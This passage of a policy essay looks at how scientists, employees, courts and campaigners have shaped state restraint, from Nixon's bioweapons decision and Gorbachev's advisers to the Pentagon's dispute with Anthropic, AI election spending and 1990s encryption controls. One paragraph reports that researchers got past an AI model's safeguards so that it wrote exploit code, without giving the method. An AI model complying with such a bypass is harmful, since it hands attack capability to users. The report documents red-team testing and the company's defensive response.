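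The sheep could still have mattered indirectly. Anger over chemical weapons helped bring about the review, because Laird was facing hostile questions about the whole program. Nixon could then answer the critics by giving up the weapons his officials valued least, and Meselson's argument helped him present this as in the national interest. At a 2018 symposium in Meselson's honor, the former defense secretary Ashton Carter called him more responsible than anyone for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that followed. But tributes tend to be generous, and Meselson was responsible for neither the weapons' low military value nor the British proposal for a treaty.

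Meselson's influence is easier to see in a smaller decision. The November announcement had left open what to do about toxins, poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them all, Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger recommended Laird's position. In February 1970, Nixon instead renounced all toxins, as Meselson had urged in a memo.

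Kissinger later told Meselson that the only section of the memo that had mattered to Nixon was the one on the president's "authority and credibility." Meselson had built that section around a *Washington Post* editorial in which, as he remembers it, the paper asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, so either Meselson misremembers the wording or the editorial was wrong. Nixon's view is also known only through Kissinger and then Meselson, decades later. A surviving copy with an assistant's markings is better evidence that the White House used the memo. Nixon also chose Meselson's position over his own adviser's recommendation. But the State Department had argued for the same position, and nobody had an immediate military use for toxins.

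### Soviet scientists and Gorbachev

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that centralized power makes a state harder for outsiders to reach but quicker to change once they reach its leader. A few Soviet physicists, including Yevgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had both foreign contacts and access to Gorbachev when he led the country.

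Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and invited the United States to do the same. American arms control groups had been suggesting a moratorium to Soviet contacts, and Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who co-led an international physicians' movement, later urged Gorbachev to extend it. The Reagan administration refused to join, giving as one reason that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 Velikhov's academy agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to let American seismologists monitor the Semipalatinsk test site. By July the seismologists were recording near the site, and private American donors openly paid for their side of the project.

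The evidence for outside influence is stronger for the monitoring than for the moratorium. The Soviet military disliked having foreigners with instruments near a secret site and was very unlikely to have proposed the monitoring itself. But Soviet leaders had called for test bans since the 1950s, and a pause was good publicity. The United States kept testing throughout the moratorium, and Gorbachev resumed Soviet tests in February 1987.

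Velikhov and his colleagues also advised Gorbachev on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program announced in 1983. Soviet weapons designers wanted a large program of their own. The physicists, who had compared calculations with American critics, replied that decoys and extra warheads would defeat the American system for far less money. Gorbachev paid for some research but did not try to match the American effort. In February 1987 he also dropped his demand for limits on Reagan's program as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile two months earlier, had recommended this at a Moscow forum that month.

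Gorbachev had other reasons for both choices. The Soviet economy was struggling, and his political adviser Alexander Yakovlev also wanted to separate the missile treaty from the dispute over defenses. Evangelista makes a good case that the scientists gave Gorbachev workable options and technical reasons to resist the military. It is harder to show that he would have chosen differently without them. The Soviet authorities also decided which scientists could meet foreigners, so this route of influence existed only with official permission.

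### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspections. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist and another vice president of the Academy, helped persuade Soviet leaders that genetic engineering would produce better weapons.

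In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first considered this plausible. In the 1990s he led the investigation that traced the outbreak to the plant. The biological weapons program continued throughout Gorbachev's rule, including the months when American seismologists worked near Semipalatinsk. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Veterans of the program have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too.

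Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons lasted in the United States but did not lead the Soviet Union to show restraint. American officials could accept the risk that the Soviets would not follow because they had judged the weapons to be of little value. They would find that risk much harder to accept with a technology they considered decisive.

### A government-run AI project

American companies build the leading AI models, and the government can buy the models or issue orders to the companies. Some people want a larger role for the state. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

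A classified government AI project would make public opposition harder. AI researchers can now resign and give interviews about what worries them, but in a classified program they could go to prison for revealing the same details. Weapons developed by the project might fall under Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that the defense secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programs and brief only the leaders of a few congressional committees and selected staff. Other members of Congress would then vote on funding for work they knew almost nothing about.

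Secrecy might do less to keep a program from rivals than from the public. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project years before American voters did. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied the spying at Los Alamos and concluded that, under similar security, an AI project would still leak enough key ideas to keep rival teams close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organization.

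Unlike the bomb in 1945, AI is already in public use and its data centers are visible, so a campaign could form before a government project began. The success of 1946 suggests that campaigners would have the best chance while Congress was writing the law that set up the project, when they could still press for civilian control, outside inspectors or wider reporting. After that, they would depend much more on insiders like Meselson.

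### How a state could make its restraint believable

Patell and Guest argue that China or another adversary might start a war if it feared that powerful AI was about to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning the ability to get its way in everything and keep that ability indefinitely. They propose restraint, by which they mean showing that the United States would not use such an advantage to threaten an adversary's survival. They do not propose that it stop building AI.

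In the paper's model, an aggressive government that gains V from dominating its rival will keep a promise not to attack only if it would lose at least V by breaking it. Suppose V is 100. If the government loses 40 in reputation by breaking its promise, it still comes out 60 ahead. Giving up 40 in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because the government then ends up with 60 if it attacks and −40 if it doesn't, so attacking still gains it 100. This is why the paper finds little value in gestures that involve the same loss whatever the government does later.

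The penalty is also hard to set because the gains from powerful AI could be so large that a sum that looks enormous today becomes trivial, and because governments change. A rival might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect power to corrupt whoever holds it. Voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A domestic campaign that made them care about the promise would raise the penalty, which is one way advocacy could make a government more credible.

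Patell and Guest start with measures the United States could take soon:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave.
- The Pentagon could stop using the reporting waiver for weapons derived from AI.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could tighten the rules on reporting covert action.

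The wording of new rules for AI weapons would affect which attacks they covered. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, so an attack by machines that ended in an afternoon might not count. New rules meant to calm the race for these weapons could also speed it up, if a rival took them as a sign that the weapons were close.

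The stronger measures are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. But a country with overwhelming power might take them back. The United States could also build weapons that cannot fire first, or AI systems that refuse to help with an attack. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI model refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that there was no second, hidden model. The Biological Weapons Convention failed to rule out hidden programs, since the Soviet Union could point to civilian laboratories while it made weapons.

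Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would dominate and then attack. Real governments are less sure, so a modest change may be enough to reassure them. Suppose a rival would go to war only if it saw more than a 30 percent chance of being destroyed as a state. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it to attack. The product is 33.6 percent. If the new rules lower the last figure to 50 percent, the product falls to 28 percent and the rival does not go to war. These numbers are invented to illustrate why weak measures could still be worth taking.

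The most practical measures also require the government to tell more people what it is doing. Fuller reports to Congress would reassure a rival a little and give American critics more information, benefits that a government loses if it insists on complete secrecy.

### Advice and money in China

In China, companies develop most of the leading models, but the Communist Party can direct them, and no opposition party or independent court can overrule it. People who want the Party to be more cautious therefore have to rely largely on insiders. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at a study session where Xi Jinping spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency systems. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists,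 has joined Western researchers in calling for limits on what AI systems may do.

These scientists are in roughly Velikhov's position, with access to leaders and approved contacts abroad. Whether they have changed any decision is unknown. Xi's remarks show the leadership takes the subject seriously, but the party had its own reasons to want control over AI, and no minutes of its discussions are public.

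Foreign groups face much tighter limits. Under a Chinese law in force since January 2017, a foreign nonprofit must either register with the police authorities and find an approved Chinese sponsor, or get clearance for a temporary activity. It may not carry out or fund political activities, and Chinese organizations may not take money from groups that have not gone through this process. Unlike the American law on foreign agents, which mainly requires disclosure, the Chinese law gives the police a say in whether the work happens. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities and research institutes fall under other rules.

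Some people who want more AI safety work in China warn against funding it from the West. If a Western foundation sent millions of dollars to student groups and new think tanks, they argue, the government would see an attempt to subvert a national priority and might suppress AI safety research that Chinese scientists had started on their own. In the earlier formula, the chance of discovery is close to one and the backlash is large. Suppose secret funding raised the chance of restraint by 2 percentage points if it stayed secret and lowered it by 10 if the police discovered it. With a 90 percent chance of discovery, the expected effect would be a loss of 8.8 percentage points.

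Nobody has tested this, but it is a reasonable reading of the law. It applies most strongly to advocacy and hidden money, and much less to joint research that a Chinese institute has requested and its government has approved. The seismologists at Semipalatinsk had the same kind of invitation and approval, and they were useful to Gorbachev because he already wanted to prove that a test ban could be verified. A Chinese leader who wanted an agreement on AI might find foreign experts useful for similar reasons.

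American policy probably matters more to the Chinese government than grants do. If the US government announced a secret crash program to reach superhuman AI first, Chinese officials who wanted a similar program could argue for it much more easily, and the scientists urging caution would have to explain why China should trust the Americans.

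## When commercial developers hold the technology

When a private company develops an AI model, people who want to keep it out of a weapons program can pressure the company as well as the government. Engineers who can build such models are scarce and can threaten to leave, customers can cancel, and shareholders can file resolutions. A company can also write limits into its contracts or train a model to refuse certain tasks, which gives it some control over how the buyer uses the product.

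Private ownership also creates obstacles to advocacy. A company that refuses work gives up revenue, and it can spend its profits on persuading officials to relax a rule, as Nvidia did over chip sales to China. If one supplier turns a government down, the government can go to another.

Pressure on a single company has much less effect on the government when other companies can do the same work. In an invented example, four companies could do a job for the military, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing it, whatever the others do. The chance that all four refuse is about 0.8 percent. If staff at one company raise its chance of refusing to 90 percent, the chance that the military goes without rises only to about 2.4 percent. Pressure would achieve more if one company's refusal led others to refuse, and less if it made competitors more willing to take the work.

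### Google's pledge and its removal

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software, but most of its employees learned about the work only in early 2018. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology." About a dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

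Six days later Google published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training.

The evidence that the staff changed Google's decision is strong. Leaked emails showed that managers expected a small contract to grow to as much as $250 million a year, and no technical or commercial setback explains why they would have dropped it. But the Pentagon just moved the work to other contractors, and the data analysis company Palantir later built Maven into a system that commanders use across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, comparing how well OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok perform in Maven. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the military and deprived it of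 some very good engineers, but it did not end the program.

The company's restraint then weakened. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By December 2022 it was sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

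In February 2025 Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies ought to lead. That July the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

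The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google had written it and could delete it without anyone's approval, and the conditions that had produced it were gone. In 2018, military sales were a tiny part of Google's business, and the company was anxious to keep its researchers. By 2025, the technology industry had laid off many workers, AI had become central to Google's future, and its competitors were already selling to the Pentagon.

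### Microsoft cuts off one unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft ordered a review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The company's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

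Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year, and some shareholders had filed a resolution to ask how the company checked its customers' conduct. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acted only after journalists published specific facts, so their reporting was probably the decisive cause. The staff campaign may have made the company respond faster.

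This step was narrower than Google's, since Microsoft enforced an existing rule and kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data off the Dutch servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the unit still had the recordings after losing Microsoft as a supplier.

Microsoft said it does not look at its customers' content, so it would have had trouble discovering the breach on its own. A contractual limit depends on someone noticing when the customer violates it, and violations are even harder to notice on a classified military network.

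### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic tried to keep limits on the use of its models before the disputed use took place. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using the company's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court petition summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

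American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive sets up a review for them, so accepting a demand for all lawful uses would have left the decision with officials. Supporters of the government think it belongs there. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) told the appeals court that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives, but it supports buying from another vendor more clearly than it supports punishing the company.

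On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The Defense Department could instead have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out.

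Michael has described the disputed terms much more broadly. In a CNBC interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. He may have been describing the company's standard terms rather than its last offer. The difference matters because a defense ministry has little use for a supplier that refuses all weapons work, but could still get most of what it needs from one that refuses two specific uses.

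### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26 and again in August, when she struck down one designation as a violation of the First Amendment. She called the evidence officials submitted "slim" and found that they had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government.

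In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the challenge to it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25 the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude itself. The department could therefore reasonably fear that the company might change the model to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. The two judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that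 the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing in a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* that a contractor that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

The two rulings are consistent. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and held only that the second law does not require a bad motive on the company's part. So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

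On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. Several technology trade associations had already backed Anthropic in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). According to the petition, the case drew 15 outside briefs, and AFPI says it filed the only one supporting the government. On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

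### What the refusal changed

Anthropic had leverage for a few months. The Pentagon used its models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, which suggests it could not replace them quickly. But on September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven had moved months earlier.

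Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company supplied it. The Pentagon now uses several, so the next company that forbids a particular use of its model will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

The move had some drawbacks, but they are hard to measure. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. But the official mainly complained that GenAI.mil cannot run AI agents or connect to an inbox, which would be a problem with any company's model.

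OpenAI's conduct makes the dispute harder to interpret. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. These limits seem to closely resemble the two Anthropic insisted on, yet the Pentagon expanded its use of ChatGPT. OpenAI may have accepted weaker wording or left more of the interpretation to the department. OpenAI also said companies should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone." The administration may also have objected to Anthropic more than to the limits, which would fit Lin's finding about its motive.

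If OpenAI's limits hold in practice, the restrictions Anthropic wanted have partly survived at a competitor. Otherwise, the Pentagon has what it asked for. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they can't see how the Pentagon uses the models on classified networks.

Investors backed Anthropic despite the punishment. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. But on November 19 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering. The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. A company with so many other customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, though few military contractors are in that position.

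### The June suspension

In June 2026 the government stopped a commercial developer from offering two of its products. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that it gave to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

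Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and found them extraordinarily strong.

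Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and were not legally required to. Amazon's research clearly started the process, but it isn't known whether its executives asked for this result.

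The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the letter covered every foreign person.

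A more basic doubt was whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated similar remote access to software as outside its controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that a competitor could send a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, but finds it unconvincing. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the paper argues, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't make access to it a controlled release.

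Opposition came quickly, much of it from people who used or depended on such tools. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress questioned the new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued.

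On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time.

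The new filter and the commitments gave officials a reason to end the suspension, and the protests added a reason to do it quickly. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the decision to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but that no official has confirmed this. It is equally cautious about reports that officials had feared a China-linked group would get access to Mythos.

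The suspension lasted 18 days, but it changed what the government could expect from other companies. An executive order of June 2 had invited developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that voluntary process. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't ideal.

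A government can therefore use a letter to stop a company's model within hours, without a new law, as long as the company runs the model on its own servers. The letter would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their founders also tried to influence which lawmakers would regulate them, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

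Leading the Future, a political network started in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI that would regulate lightly and override state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network runs one committee for Democrats, called Think Big, and one for Republicans, called American Mission. It also has a nonprofit that can buy issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First, the largest group on the other side, supports stricter oversight and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

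The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported funds | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
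| Spent on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Some of these totals are self-reported. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that Leading the Future's claim of $125 million covers its whole network in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million. Public First's spending total is also self-reported. Two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time of the count.

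### The Bores race

Alex Bores wrote New York's AI regulation law as a state legislator and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first major target. He lost the Democratic primary in June and blamed AI "oligarchs." His defeat became the industry's best evidence that it could punish a lawmaker who opposed it.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him. If money decided the race, he should have won, unless attacks work much better than praise or his opponents had other large sources of money. Voters may also have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. Leading the Future probably hurt him, since it reached many voters who had no firm opinion of him, but the totals don't show that he would have won without its spending.

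His defeat also left his law in place, though losing a primary this way can make other legislators reluctant to write their own. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told *WIRED* that the network had set out to intimidate lawmakers in this way. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats her remarks. If she is right, the network's main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced, which election results can't measure.

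### From winning races to changing law

Leading the Future's 41 winners are weak evidence of influence because many of them held safe seats. If each of its 48 candidates had an 85 percent chance of winning without its help, about 41 would be expected to win. The group did worse where the outcome was in doubt. Its Republican committee and a closely linked one spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two Republicans it backed with more than $500,000, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost.

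Public First's record is also hard to interpret. Two of its winning candidates, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, had helped write two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws before they won these races. Democrats also had a very good year in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes strong national headwinds against Republicans, even in Texas and South Carolina. Several of the Republicans that Public First supported through an affiliate lost.

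Both networks spent most heavily in primaries, where few people vote and many don't know the candidates. According to an Intercept analysis summarized by HR NEWS, they put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept says they pulled back once they saw how unpopular AI had become. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. In September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, the *New York Times* reported.

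Neither side has yet won the law it wants, and Congress has not decided whether a national framework should replace state rules. After the new members take their seats in January, a bill will still need a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democratic leaders have promised investigations and subpoenas, which require only control of a committee. The midterms therefore made hearings much more likely and the light national framework Leading the Future wants harder to pass, but they didn't make a strict federal law likely while Trump is president.

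### "Pacing the Frontier" and the White House accord

The disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were about who could use a model and for what. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier," from July 2026, addressed how fast companies develop more capable models. A company has a strong reason not to slow down alone, because competitors could take its customers and staff. A slowdown would therefore need either an agreement among the companies or a government that could bind them all.

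On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train or release a model. An auditor might find a problem that delays a release, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

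The accord is poor evidence that the letter changed government policy. It came two months later and dealt with supervision instead of speed. The public had also grown more worried about AI that year, after a series of cyberattacks that used it, and both the president and the companies had reasons to show they were responding. The letter may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but the accord would be an easy concession for companies that wanted to avoid a binding rule.

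The accord is also weaker than the terms Anthropic accepted in June. Those terms were formally voluntary, but if the company broke them, Lutnick could bring back the export controls. A company that ignores the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Since then, the states have applied more legal pressure than the accord has. On October 20, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. On November 16, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, which OpenAI called unfair. States can sue companies that break their laws, which is a large part of why Leading the Future wants Congress to override those laws.

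## When the technology is openly released

Nobody can withdraw a technology once it is published, so one government achieves little by withholding its own version if a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent. A campaign therefore gains less by persuading that government, and less still as other developers catch up.

Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a government will block the release of a dangerous AI model from 20 to 60 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone elsewhere will publish an equivalent model anyway, the campaign makes it 28 percentage points less likely that such a model becomes public. If the chance is 90 percent, the same success makes only 4 points of difference. (These numbers are invented.)

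The best-documented precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software that was already spreading, and campaigners opposed the restrictions.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had the best methods almost to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, describe the dispute that followed. They worked for an institute that campaigns for strong encryption, so their account is more reliable on events than on who deserves the credit.

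American export rules treated encryption as a munition. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but the State Department usually refused export licenses for software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency's computers to try them all. Large companies such as Microsoft made weaker versions for foreign customers. Many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so Americans often got the weak one too.

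In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. It was posted only on American sites, but foreign users soon had it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations and dropped the case in 1996. A conviction could have deterred other programmers but would not have recovered the copies already abroad. The rules were also hard to apply sensibly. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely send a cryptography textbook abroad, but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

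### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every chip's key. Two agencies would each hold half of each key and release it for authorized wiretaps. Using the chip would be voluntary, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

Only two of the 320 public comments on the Clipper chip plan were favorable. Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and companies including Apple and IBM objected, and an electronic petition drew more than 50,000 signatures. The government adopted the technology as a federal standard anyway in February 1994. That June, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could get around the wiretap feature and keep the strong encryption.

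Weak demand hurt the Clipper chip more than Blaze's discovery did. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted to buy the chip, and campaigners deserve much of the credit because they made customers distrust what had been an obscure technical standard. AT&T had already agreed to put the chip in its phones, so other companies might have followed if nobody had objected. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow," but while it was embarrassing, criminals could already avoid the chip by using PGP.

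The administration then offered to let companies export stronger encryption products if approved third parties held a spare key. This would have worked only if other countries had imposed similar rules, because foreign customers could otherwise buy products without a spare key. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea, and the European Commission rejected it.

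### The Bernstein case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, for his academic paper and for instructions in English. He sued, and the department later conceded that the paper was exempt.

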